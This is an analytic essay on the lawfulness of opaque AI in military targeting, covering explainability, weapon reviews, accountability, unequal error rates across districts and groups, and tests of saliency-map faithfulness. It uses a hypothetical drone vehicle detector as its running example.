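Hardly anyone disputes that a person must make the judgement, but it is less clear that the person must know why the system flagged a target. In the farmyard case, the analyst can open the image, look for a gun barrel, compare last week's pictures and ask for a second pass. If the barrel is there, the analyst has verified the target without learning why the detector gave it 0.94. Like an anonymous tip, a detection can be worth following up even if its basis is unknown.

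But suppose a different system combines phone records, journeys and contacts, and gives a man in one of the valley towns a score of 0.94 as a probable fighter. The analyst can't look for a gun barrel, as with a vehicle, and may have nothing to check without knowing which calls and journeys raised the score. Sullivan thinks AI holds its greatest promise in distinction, but is more doubtful about using it to identify civilians who lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. The US Navy's legal handbook tells combatants to make "an honest determination" about such people from all the relevant facts available, and a bare score is hardly such a fact. The argument that the law requires an explanation is therefore much stronger for systems that draw conclusions about people than for systems that point at vehicles.

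Some scholars also dispute how opaque these systems are. Kroll argues in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that people can always understand software at a higher level, through its design and goals and through its inputs, outputs and outcomes. The air force can find out which country's exercises supplied the training images and how many false alarms each village gets. This information would help a commander decide how far to trust the list, which is a large part of taking precautions. But the analyst still wouldn't know whether this particular score came from a vehicle or from mud.

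Sullivan considers proportionality harder for AI than distinction because it requires balancing two unlike things whose value keeps changing. Germany has stated that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible. If software simply marked the farmyard strike as proportionate, the commander would not know what value it had assigned to the vehicle or the family, and would have lost control of the decision. An estimate of civilian deaths is easier to use because the commander still does the balancing, but its assumptions still matter. An estimate of no deaths may be based on the assumption that the family is out in the fields, which would make it useless for a strike at night.

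*The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) traces this reliance on numbers back to the Vietnam War. It argues that relying too much on computational models could displace the qualitative judgement that proportionality needs, and might make civilian harm seem normal. An explanation would not necessarily prevent this, since a commander can defer to a number even when it is well explained.

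### Opaque weapons

Kwik and van Engers also conclude that using a fully opaque weapon could violate the law, but they ask less of the commander than Sullivan does. They focus on physical weapon systems and exclude software that only supports decisions, so their conclusion does not directly cover the detector on the analyst's computer. Their conclusion would apply if the air force connected the detector to a munition.

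Kwik and van Engers begin their argument with the review of weapons before any attack. The law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning nobody can direct them at a military objective or control their effects. The Yugoslav war crimes tribunal treated the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate in an attack on Zagreb because it could not be aimed at specific targets there. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for problems like this. With an opaque model, reviewers can measure past performance but struggle to guarantee that it will continue in places unlike those in the training data. Kwik and van Engers therefore want developers to build in interpretability early, when engineers can still find and fix hidden faults.

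They think it would be unreasonable to expect a commander to interpret the algorithm at the moment of attack. Lives are at stake, there is seldom an expert at hand, and nobody can rewrite the model in the field. The commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in that situation. The developers' findings should reach the commander as plain restrictions, such as an instruction not to use the detector in dry weather. After an attack goes wrong, investigators need to know why, because the law requires states to suppress violations and prevent them from happening again.

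The ICRC goes further in its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025). It argues that if opacity prevents users from understanding, predicting or explaining an autonomous weapon's output, they lack control over its effects, which makes the weapon indiscriminate by nature. It wants a treaty to ban such weapons. The wording leaves unclear whether the ban would cover a munition that behaves very predictably but whose individual choices nobody can explain. In one place, the submission describes the ban as covering weapons that users cannot "understand, predict and explain", and in another as covering those they cannot "understand, explain or predict". A treaty would have to specify whether failing one of these conditions is enough.

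### Dogs, radars and scouts

The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks explanations matter much less to soldiers than these arguments suggest. He points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that armed forces have used autonomous weapons for decades, many of them without AI. An anti-radiation missile, for example, homes in on radar signals. Its crew must learn through training when it will and won't work, but doesn't need to be able to repair or redesign it.

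Wood accepts that learned systems are different, but expects explanations to help engineers most. If a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. If someone is supervising, a short explanation will probably leave out the subtle factors that caused an error, and a full one will take too long to read in combat. Explanations could even do harm, because commanders might assume that anyone with general training can operate a system that provides them, or treat them as a formality before deployment.

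Wood would rather have soldiers work with AI as handlers work with combat dogs. A dog's mind is opaque, but its handler can predict its behaviour well, usually better than an animal psychologist who understands dogs in general. Wood's own dog, Buddy, has at least six kinds of sniffing, including one for hoping there is food and one for knowing there is. Telling a stranger that the second kind is faster and more frantic wouldn't help much, because the stranger doesn't know how Buddy normally sniffs.

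This is a good description of an analyst who has used one detector for a year and knows which barns it misidentifies. But a handler sees the result of a dog's behaviour within seconds, thousands of times, and works with the same dog the next day. The analyst may find out whether the detector was right for only a few boxes, weeks later, and an overnight retraining can make some of that experience useless. Wood's approach requires deep familiarity with one system, which is hard to combine with the Pentagon's plan to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release.

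Wood also assumes that good-faith developers will set systems conservatively, so that they make few false identifications even if they miss some targets. The detector isn't set that way, since 198 of its 288 boxes are wrong. That may be a sensible setting for a search tool whose results a person will check, but it makes the farmer's safety depend on that check.

A commander does not personally need to know how every source works. Commanders already rely on radars they couldn't explain and on scouts, whose brains nobody fully understands how to explain. However, engineers understand a radar's physics and know what commonly causes false returns, and a commander can radio a scout to ask how far away the vehicle was and whether it had a gun. The scout's answers may be partly rationalisation (Wood notes that people are opaque even to themselves), but the commander can compare them with the map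 and the weather. A detector offers nothing similar unless its explanations are faithful.

### Whether AI should have to beat a fallible human

Human soldiers make terrible mistakes, so it may seem unfair to reject a detector that makes fewer. *Beyond the Ban*, which compares how well autonomous weapons and soldiers comply with the law, describes a debate between "techno-pessimists", who believe such weapons will never be able to comply, and "techno-optimists", who believe they eventually will and could make war less violent. If the optimists are right about a particular weapon, banning it for being opaque could lead to more civilian deaths. Kwik and van Engers acknowledge this problem but leave open how to balance performance against explainability. They returned to the question in a later chapter, the Asser Institute's *Performance or explainability* (2024), which proposes a guideline for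 decision-makers based on existing legal principles.

Boothby's reply, that people can identify human errors and learn from them, is only partly convincing. In one respect, a frozen model is easier to test than a soldier. Engineers can run the farmyard image again with the mud edited out and see whether the score falls, but they can't recreate a tired analyst's state of mind to run the same test. However, the engineers need the original image, the right version of the model and a reason to suspect that the mud mattered. Until they find the fault, every copy of the detector will repeat it, whereas one analyst's bad habit might affect only that analyst's own work.

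If an explanation shows that the detector has learned to recognise mud, engineers know to test it in dry weather, a need they would not have discovered from another hundred spring trials. Explanations used this way serve engineers, as Wood says, but they also produce the plain restrictions that Kwik and van Engers want commanders to have, so the two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest.

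### When predictability can replace understanding

In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel distinguishes technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it behaves consistently, while its operational predictability also depends on what it will encounter. Wood quotes the example of a very reliable drone that maps a network of tunnels. Its operators cannot know exactly what it will do inside, because they don't know what is there. Wood replies that this is just as true of a soldier in the tunnels, and that the important question is whether people can predict what the system will do given particular inputs.

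That is the right question for judging the machine, but a commander also has to predict the result. Suppose most of the enemy leave the district overnight, so that only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles are military. The detector finds 9 of them and again flags about 2 per cent of the civilian vehicles, or roughly 200. It is performing exactly as it did in testing, yet its precision has fallen from about 31 per cent to about 4 per cent. Knowing that the enemy had left would have helped the commander predict this, but understanding the detector's weights would not.

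Predictability is a reasonable substitute for understanding when conditions are close to those of the tests, people know how the system tends to fail, and someone can catch a failure before it does harm. A missile-defence gun over open sea may come close to meeting these conditions. Learned systems often don't, for reasons Holland Michel explains in later work. According to UNIDIR, that study found that autonomous systems are liable to failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", so a good record does not rule out a new kind of mistake. The risk is greater in war because the enemy is looking for conditions that nobody tested.

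The 2020 study left open how much predictability is enough. Its recommendations, as listed in *UNIDIR New Report on the Predictability and Understandability in Military AI*, include studying what determines the appropriate level and developing standard metrics to grade it.

### Boothby's questions about tests, linked systems and lawful issue

Boothby asked in June 2026 whether test results are a sufficient basis for "explaining" outcomes when the method behind them is unknown. He raises more questions than he answers, but he expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. They would set thresholds in national policy and measure each system against them, perhaps on a scale from zero to ten. A decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score.

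This would improve on "appropriate", since an air force would have to write down a number for its detector. But Boothby also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system misperform, including bias, hacking and deception by the AI itself. If Holland Michel is right that some failures are impossible to anticipate, no such list can be complete. Tests can therefore replace an explanation only if someone decides how much unexplained risk to accept. The law allows some risk. Kwik and van Engers observe that no weapon has ever been perfectly accurate, and urge states to consider what standard of reliability, possibly numerical, would be acceptable for opaque AI.

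Linked systems make that decision harder. Suppose the detector passes the farmyard box to a program that tracks vehicles, then to one that estimates civilian casualties and then to one that recommends a munition. If each of the four is right 95 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only about 81 per cent of the time. The errors may not be independent, because a wrong label from the detector can cause errors in every later program. The commander might see only one recommendation. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which comments on a 2024 report by Holland Michel, warns that merging steps in this way could leave the user with one choice, whether to rely on the system.

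Commanders may traditionally assume that the systems issued to them are lawful, because a state is supposed to review a weapon before acquiring it. Boothby suggests that the same should hold for AI, including decision support, as long as the commander stays within the limits in the state's instructions. This seems reasonable, since a battalion commander can hardly audit a neural network, but it depends on a review having taken place. The ICRC says states must review decision support systems that form part of the process in which a weapon is used. If an air force skips the review because the detector is "only" software, its commanders have little basis for assuming that the detector is lawful.

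Even a proper review would not settle the farmyard case, because a state can lawfully issue a detector whose top box in a given case is a tractor, just as it can lawfully issue a rifle that a soldier then uses unlawfully.

### Blame

Responsibility for an attack is hard to assign when nobody involved could have foreseen the error. Kwik and van Engers explain that the International Criminal Court's usual standard requires a defendant to have known that the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems accept less, such as awareness of a risk, but a user who had no idea the risk existed would not meet that standard either. They compare this problem with an American case in which a court convicted a trader whose algorithm placed fake orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for that function. If the algorithm had been programmed only to make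 money and had learned to place fake orders on its own, proving intent would have been much harder.

In the drone example, nobody intended the detector to mistake fodder trucks for military ones. After a strike on a hill village, an inquiry might find that the engineers hadn't known about the canvas covers, the commander had followed the instructions and the analyst had followed their training. In that case, there may be no individual who had the knowledge that a serious crime requires, though the state could still be responsible for a breach. People who preferred not to ask how the detector worked could also use its opacity as a convenient defence.

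The opposite danger is that the analyst is blamed for approving the box when nothing on the screen or in the training indicated a problem. The ICRC's view that people, not machines, are responsible for an attack is legally sound, but holding the analyst responsible is fair only if the air force provided the means to make an informed decision. Wood would hold a handler responsible for a dog's mistakes, but this also assumes that the handler had time to get to know the dog.

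Explanations could help with both problems by showing who knew what. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suggested that if operators reviewed a weapon's explanations in simulation before deciding which tasks to give it, investigators could trace responsibility to whoever made that decision. Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty article on weapon reviews, argues in *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* for making explicability a legal requirement. That would rule out some systems and give reviewers and courts explanations to examine for the rest. A record of the warnings each person received would also help show who knew what, without explaining any individual score.

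### The Red Cross on decision support

Much of this now matters for software that only advises. The ICRC's *Deciding under algorithms* (2026) describes AI decision support as fully integrated into current conflicts and used mainly for planning, targeting and assessing the effects of attacks.

The ICRC's position has become firmer. In 2024, it wrote that relying solely on one system's output for a legal assessment was "unlikely to satisfy" the duty to consider all available information. By April 2025, it said that users "must not" do so and have to cross-check outputs against other intelligence. In the farmyard case, cross-checking means looking for the gun barrel. The ICRC also recommends specific training, deliberate pauses for thought, and interfaces that help users understand the causal link between inputs and outputs and let them challenge the result.

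These recommendations differ in legal force. Cross-checking follows fairly directly from the rule of precautions. The ICRC says developers "should" make interfaces explainable, in a list it describes as preliminary. This is good advice on complying with the law, but courts are not obliged to treat it as law. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) is stricter. It calls for a moratorium until states take several steps, including requiring explainability and predictability in all systems. Taken literally, that requirement would cover the detector even if analysts verified every box by eye.

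Engineers would still have to turn any of these positions into a design. They would have to decide, for example, what to put on the analyst's screen, which the principle "take constant care" does not specify. In *Risks to IHL Compliance*, a presentation in Brussels, Kwik (2026) described developers without legal training struggling to convert abstract principles into concrete specifications, and commanders applying the same principles to systems whose technical details they may not understand.

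### Legal premises and factual ones

Legal argument can settle some points. A person has to make the judgement, a high score alone cannot justify a strike, and a commander does not need to understand a model's weights. Legal argument also supports the view that the need for an explanation depends on what else the analyst can check. If there is independent evidence of the target, the law probably does not require the system's reasons as well. If the system's inference is the only evidence, acting on it without knowing its grounds is very hard to reconcile with the rules on distinction or precautions.

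The rest depends on facts that lawyers and philosophers have mostly had to assume. Sullivan's remedy works only if an explanation correctly identifies what produced the score, and if a commander who reads it rejects more of the incorrect boxes. Wood's remedy works only if handlers get enough feedback to learn how a system behaves before it is replaced. Boothby's thresholds require tests under conditions that resemble the next war. An analyst with 288 boxes also needs time to check them. If the air force allows thirty seconds for each, the cross-check that makes an opaque detector lawful may be a formality.

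## What fairness means when errors fall unequally

The Defense Innovation Board chose the word "equitable" over "fair" in its 2019 principles because the US military has a mantra that "fights should not be fair", and a large enough advantage may deter an opponent from fighting at all. The Board thought the principle might apply more to non-combat uses than to combat, because the Department of Defense already intends to harm its adversaries when law and ethics allow, and using AI to do so doesn't change the rules. It also argued that some bias is good, and wanted systems to be biased towards hitting enemy combatants and away from harming civilians.

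These are good reasons not to promise fairness to the enemy, but they hardly apply to the farmer with the tractor, whom nobody intends to harm.

### Enemies, civilians and a force's own personnel

An army owes enemy fighters protection once they surrender, even though it doesn't owe them an equal chance of winning. A machine can provide that protection unequally. In February 2025, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) invited 15 experts to discuss hypothetical cases. One involved a loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target. This one would not attack if it detected arms raised above the head. Several participants objected that people signal surrender differently in different cultures, according to SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. Surrender is also rare, so training data contain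 few examples of it. The munition might kill soldiers who surrendered with another gesture.

Fairness to a force's own personnel is more like fairness in civilian life. The Board worried about software that selects people for promotion by learning from past promotions. It cited Amazon, which abandoned an experimental recruiting model that favoured men, probably because most of the applications it learned from came from men. It also cited a 2016 ruling against Idaho's automated formula for disability benefits, which used flawed data and produced disproportionate results for different groups. That formula may not have been AI. The Board wanted personnel to be able to dispute such evaluations. Civilians near a battlefield have more to lose than an officer who misses a promotion, and they have no comparable way to object before a strike.

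The two biases the Board wants also conflict. Lowering a given detector's cut-off score finds more tanks but also flags more tractors as tanks. A better detector could find more tanks and flag fewer tractors, but someone would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept for each tank found, and the Board's principle doesn't settle that.

### One detector in two districts

Suppose the air force tries a new detector that finds 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. Both rates are the same in two districts with 1,000 vehicles each. The only difference is that 100 of the vehicles are military in the first district and 20 in the second.

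| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 100 | 20 |
| Civilian vehicles | 900 | 980 |
| Military vehicles flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 45 | 49 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 67% | 27% |

A civilian driver runs the same risk of a false alarm in both districts. But 90 of the 135 flags are correct in the first district and only 18 of 67 in the second. Precision falls although the detector hasn't changed, as it did when most of the enemy left overnight.

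Calibration across both districts can hide the difference between them. Of the 202 flags in total, 108 are correct, or 53 per cent. If the screen showed 53 per cent confidence for every flag, the detector would be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated in each district. In the second district, the stated confidence would be about twice the share of flags that are correct.

Whether this is unfair to the second district depends on which measure matters. The drivers' risks are equal, and the detector flags nearly the same number of civilian vehicles in both districts. But if the air force attacked every flagged vehicle without checking, a third of its strikes in the first district would hit civilian vehicles, compared with nearly three-quarters in the second.

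To reach 67 per cent precision in the second district while still finding 18 military vehicles, the detector could raise only 9 false alarms among 980 civilian vehicles, a false positive rate of about 0.9 per cent. A flag would then be equally likely to be correct in both districts, but civilian drivers in the first would be more than five times as likely to set off a false alarm as those in the second. Engineers might not be able to achieve this, because a cut-off high enough to remove 40 false alarms would probably also remove some of the 18 correct flags.

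### Why the rates cannot all be equal

Two papers prove that this problem is general. Both followed a dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica journalists had found that, among people who did not reoffend, the software labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its maker replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

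Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) explains why, using an equation that follows from the definitions. If p is the base rate, then:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of real cases found

With a precision of two-thirds and 90 per cent of military vehicles found, the false positive rate in the first district is 100/900 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 5 per cent. In the second it is 20/980 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.9 per cent. If two places have the same precision and the same share of cases found but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the detector never raises a false alarm or never finds anything.

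*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, reaches a similar result for scores. It considers three conditions that sound fair. Scores should be calibrated within each group, the average score for harmless cases should be the same in every group, and the average score for real cases should also be the same in every group.

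In the two districts, let x be the average score of a civilian vehicle and y the average score of a military one. If the scores are calibrated, they must add up to the number of military vehicles in each district:

900x + 100y = 100

980x + 20y = 20

The first equation gives x = (1 − y)/9 and the second gives x = (1 − y)/49. Both hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, so the detector must give every military vehicle a score of 1 and every civilian vehicle a score of 0. When base rates are unequal, only a perfect detector can meet all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a system can come close to meeting them all only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

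The theorems don't make every gap unavoidable. The detector has a higher false positive rate in the hill villages, and engineers may be able to narrow that gap with better images. An auditor needs to compare both precision and false positive rates between villages, because precision alone might lead them to blame the detector for a difference in base rates, and false positive rates alone wouldn't show that most flags in the second district are wrong. Equal false positive rates are also a poor goal on their own, because the air force could achieve them by adding false alarms in the valley.

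### What an operator needs to read a flag

An analyst can't tell how likely a flagged vehicle is to be military without knowing roughly how many military vehicles are in the district. Nobody has an exact count in a war, but the analyst can estimate it from the number of flags. If m of the 1,000 vehicles are military, the expected number of flags is 0.9m + 0.05(1,000 − m), so the estimate of m is (flags − 50)/0.85. With 135 flags, the estimate is 100 military vehicles, and with 67 flags it is 20. Software could do this calculation and show the analyst an estimated precision for each district.

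The estimate is accurate only if the error rates behind it are. Suppose fodder trucks raise the false positive rate in the second district to 8 per cent without anyone noticing. The detector now produces about 96 flags, of which 18 are correct. The formula suggests that there are 54 military vehicles and that about half the flags are right, but fewer than one in five are. The analyst can't tell from the flags alone whether the district has more military vehicles or the detector is making more errors there. Someone would have to check a sample of the flags by other means, such as a closer drone pass.

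A base rate can also make an analyst careless. In the first district, a third of the flagged vehicles are still civilian, and their owners merely live near enemy forces. The base rate is a good guide to how much more evidence the analyst needs, but it is not evidence about any particular truck.

### How unintended bias gets in

In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish a neutral meaning of bias from a critical one. In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, which may be what its buyer wants. In the critical sense, bias means treating some groups of people unfairly. States have disagreed in UN talks about whether bias can be wanted, partly because they haven't settled on a definition. Blanchard and Bruun suggest using the term for skewed performance that leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending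 on characteristics such as race, gender or class.

Training data are the most familiar source of unequal errors. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of software that identifies legally protected buildings but was trained on Western civilian architecture, such as churches. It could miss protected buildings elsewhere. SIPRI describes a similar problem with a system that looks for civilians near a target but was trained without images of people in wheelchairs.

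Chandler (2021) points out in *Does Military AI Have Gender?*, a UNIDIR study, that a sample can match the population perfectly and still contain gender bias, because the population itself is unequal. A model trained on a complete and accurate record of past promotions would learn whatever prejudices had shaped them.

People also introduce bias when they label the data. If the people marking the drone images assumed that every canvas-covered truck was military, the detector would learn their mistake. A test that used the same labels would count the detector's false alarms as correct detections.

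Many systems also rely on proxies for things that sensors can't observe directly. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, imagine a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy membership, although migrant workers may use them heavily. SIPRI describes the reverse case, in which software that estimates how many civilians are present from phone activity overlooks people with little phone access.

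A system that was accurate at the start of a war may not stay accurate. SIPRI notes that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to as much as 30 per cent during conflict, so pre-war data would under-represent them. Civilians also change their routes and routines during a war.

Finally, bias can come from how and where people use a system. A model that learns from feedback may come to reflect the preferences of the analyst who uses it. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. Even software with equal error rates would have produced most of its false accusations there.

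SIPRI groups the resulting harms into two kinds: mistaking civilians for threats and failing to detect civilians at all. The second may be harder to catch. An analyst can question a wrongly flagged tractor because it appears on their list, but a family that the software misses doesn't appear anywhere, so the commander sees only a lower estimate of civilian harm.

### Measurements of unequal error

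The most detailed measurements come from face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests companies' software on large, non-public collections of photographs. To measure false matches, it compares good portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each program's cut-off so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons produce a false match overall, as NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains.

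FAS summarises the results as of March 2025. The top-performing program wrongly matched about 1 in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, but about 1 in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. FAS puts the exact ratio between these two rates at 358. Among the ten best programs, the false match rate was on average about 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for people aged 20 to 35.

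Missed matches varied much less between groups. NIST attributes them largely to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. False matches can happen even with excellent photographs, because a program may score two different people from one group as more similar than two different people from another. This may happen because its training data contained few people from the first group.

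The ratio of 358 compares two extremes, and FAS warns that estimates for narrow groups are noisy. Cameras may also differ between countries, and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one face recognition company told FAS that in practice the gap between racial groups was a factor of about 1.5. Although this is the company's own figure, it is so far below 23 that it is reason not to assume NIST's ratios apply unchanged in the field. The gap could also be larger in the field, since FAS cites some evidence that differences grow as images get harder to match.

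Small error rates matter more when software searches a list. Suppose a checkpoint compares each traveller with a watch list of 1,500 people from the same demographic group. If each comparison has a 1 in 15,000 chance of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, an innocent traveller has about a 10 per cent chance of matching someone. If the chance were 1 in 50, the same traveller would match about 30 people. Real search systems may use stricter cut-offs, and some don't compare entries one by one, so NIST has to test searches separately.

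In June 2026, Patrick Grother of NIST presented results from such tests in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026). In one example, the cut-off was meant to give a false match in about 1 in 500 searches, but the rate was 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Grother had explained in an earlier NIST release that a phone failing to recognise its owner is a nuisance, but a false match in a search is serious because it puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

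A guard who reviews the matches might not correct the imbalance. FAS notes that people recognise faces of their own race more accurately than faces of other races, and Grother lists unfamiliar demographic groups among the cases where software is far better than people. A foreign soldier at the checkpoint could therefore have trouble with the same faces that the software tends to misidentify.

Some of these gaps are avoidable. FAS found that some companies substantially reduced the ratio between groups within two or three years, while others let it grow even as their overall accuracy improved. Better data help, but equal numbers of images may not be enough. One dataset had equal numbers of images for four racial groups, yet the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. In some experiments, balanced data still produced unequal results.

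The accuracy of object recognition also varies by region. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), Terrance DeVries and colleagues tested commercial systems on photographs of household items from around the world. The systems were about 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on items from the United States than on items from Somalia or Burkina Faso. One system mistook bars of soap in a Nepali home for food. Current systems are probably much better, but the mistake is similar to the one with the fodder trucks.

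An air force could run similar tests on its own detector, comparing villages instead of countries. Few if any such results are public for targeting systems. The face recognition ratios are no substitute, because they don't measure how often a drone's software confuses a tractor with a launcher.

### What researchers know about military systems

Research on bias in military AI consists mostly of argument. Chandler acknowledges that evidence of bias is easy to find in civilian AI but that there is less research on military uses. She therefore applies civilian findings to military systems, including evidence that voice recognition, image detection and machine translation work better for men than for women. That evidence is a good reason to test whether a military transcription tool makes more errors with women's voices.

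Chandler also warns that models may be less likely to recognise civilian men as non-combatants. Reports of men being targeted by profile make this concern more pressing. Evidence from civilian software is less useful here, because a system that recognises men's faces and voices accurately could still misjudge what those men are doing. The mistake would come from assumptions about who fights, which designers can build into labels and proxies.

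SIPRI drew on published research, five interviews and its workshop. It explains in detail how bias could lead to an unlawful attack, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. For example, nobody counted how many migrant workers the phone-card rule would flag. Bruun and Bo's article is a short version of the same research, so it adds no independent evidence. DCAF (2026), a Geneva centre that works on security governance, brought together 36 experts to discuss how gender analysis could help armed forces comply with the law, so its evidence is also expert judgement.

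Most of the experts SIPRI consulted wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas and limit their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. They reasoned that a system is more vulnerable to bias when it has to interpret human behaviour. A temporary command post is harder to identify than a weapons store because its status depends on what people do there, and software might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity. This fits the legal argument that opaque systems are more troubling when they draw conclusions about people than when they identify vehicles.

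SIPRI acknowledges that its remedies have drawbacks. Collecting data that better represent the local population may require more surveillance of it. Many military systems also build on general-purpose models from private companies, whose engineers may not know where an armed force will use them. And training analysts to look for bias could overburden them, since they already have too little time.

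The philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo gave a reason for concern even without measurements. She told a later House of Lords inquiry that AI makes mistakes as humans do, but on a much larger scale (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). This shows how far a bias could spread, but not how large it is.

### Whether the law of war already covers the harm

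A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for a separate principle of fairness. The law already requires commanders to verify targets and spare civilians, wherever those civilians live. Doing this properly protects the hill farmer and the valley farmer alike, and failing to do it is illegal whether or not bias is involved. This argument could also make the Pentagon's 2026 rejection of "equitable AI" look harmless, at least in combat.

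SIPRI agrees that no rule in the law of war expressly mentions bias, but argues that existing rules require armed forces to deal with it. Armed forces can breach the duty to take precautions through negligence, without intending harm. If engineers could reasonably have foreseen that hill farmers use canvas-covered trucks, failing to test for the problem might itself be a violation. Bruun and Bo conclude that addressing bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice. On this view, an air force has to look for the bias because the law covers the harm, as the sceptic rightly says.

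The rule closest to a ban on bias prohibits "adverse distinction", meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. The rule clearly protects prisoners and others under a force's control, but it is unsettled whether it also applies to targeting. If it does, using software that systematically overlooks a minority when counting civilians could be unlawful discrimination as well as a failure to take precautions.

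Counting errors by group also has a practical use. Under the law, attacks are usually assessed one at a time, and a single strike on a fodder truck may look like a reasonable mistake. Ten such strikes, all in hill villages, point to a fault that someone should have found much earlier. Once the air force knows about the fault, it can't treat the next strike as an innocent mistake.

Protecting civilians equally may also require more careful review in one district than in the other. Suppose the air force wants no more than one strike in ten to hit a civilian vehicle in either district, and its analysts approve every correct flag. They would have to catch 35 of the 45 false alarms in the first district, or 78 per cent, and 47 of the 49 in the second, or 96 per cent. Giving analysts the same thirty seconds for every flag would treat the districts identically, but a much higher share of strikes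 in the second would be mistaken.

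## Whether explanations show what a model is doing

An analyst who has to catch 47 of 49 false alarms, with thirty seconds for each flag, needs to know where to look. Many proposals for intelligible AI therefore add software that explains each output, usually by marking the parts of the image that raised the score. These marks help only if they are faithful to what the model did, which is hard to check because nobody knows independently why the detector gave the farmyard box 0.94. Researchers therefore have to test explanations indirectly. They might damage the model and see whether the explanation changes, or plant a known cause and see whether the explanation includes it.

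### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of an image that mattered most to the output. On the farmyard box, the analyst might see red over the vehicle's hull, or over the churned mud behind it. For the simplest kind, software calculates each pixel's gradient, which is how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels with the largest values.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They began with a very simple model, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradients are the weights w₁ and w₂. Changing the weights must therefore change the explanation, and the same should hold for a deep network. To test this, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer at a time starting nearest the output, and redrew the maps. A network with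 random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that had explained its decisions ought to look different.

Plain gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network and highlights a coarser area. But two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random. Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a model or training data, and found them strikingly similar. On the farmyard image, a map of this kind could trace the vehicle neatly even if the model had based its score on the mud.

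Some methods gave mixed results. Integrated gradients, for example, still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, although the map no longer agreed with the original on which pixels counted for the answer and which against it. In another test, the researchers trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, yet some of their maps still looked reasonable. The researchers concluded that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

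Later studies produced more mixed results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to random weights, though results depended partly on how the researchers randomised the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the outcome also depends on the task. It used images that each contained a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape, so the correct area for each map to highlight was known. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed this version of the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the randomisation tests to object detectors, which are closer to the drone software than the classifiers tested in 2018.

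An air force would therefore have to test a method on its own detector and images rather than pick one from a published ranking. It can do this with little effort by randomising the detector's weights and redrawing the maps. A map that doesn't change is useless for finding faults in the detector, but a change shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, which is a minimal requirement.

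### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Applied to a model, they divide its output score among the input features.

Suppose the drone also carries a thermal camera, and engineers study how two cues, engine heat and vehicle shape, affect the score of one box. The score is 0.10 with neither cue, 0.40 with heat alone, 0.30 with shape alone, and 0.90 with both. How much a cue adds depends on whether the other is already there, so the method averages each cue's contribution over both orders of adding them.

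| Order | Heat adds | Shape adds |
|---|---|---|
| Heat first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
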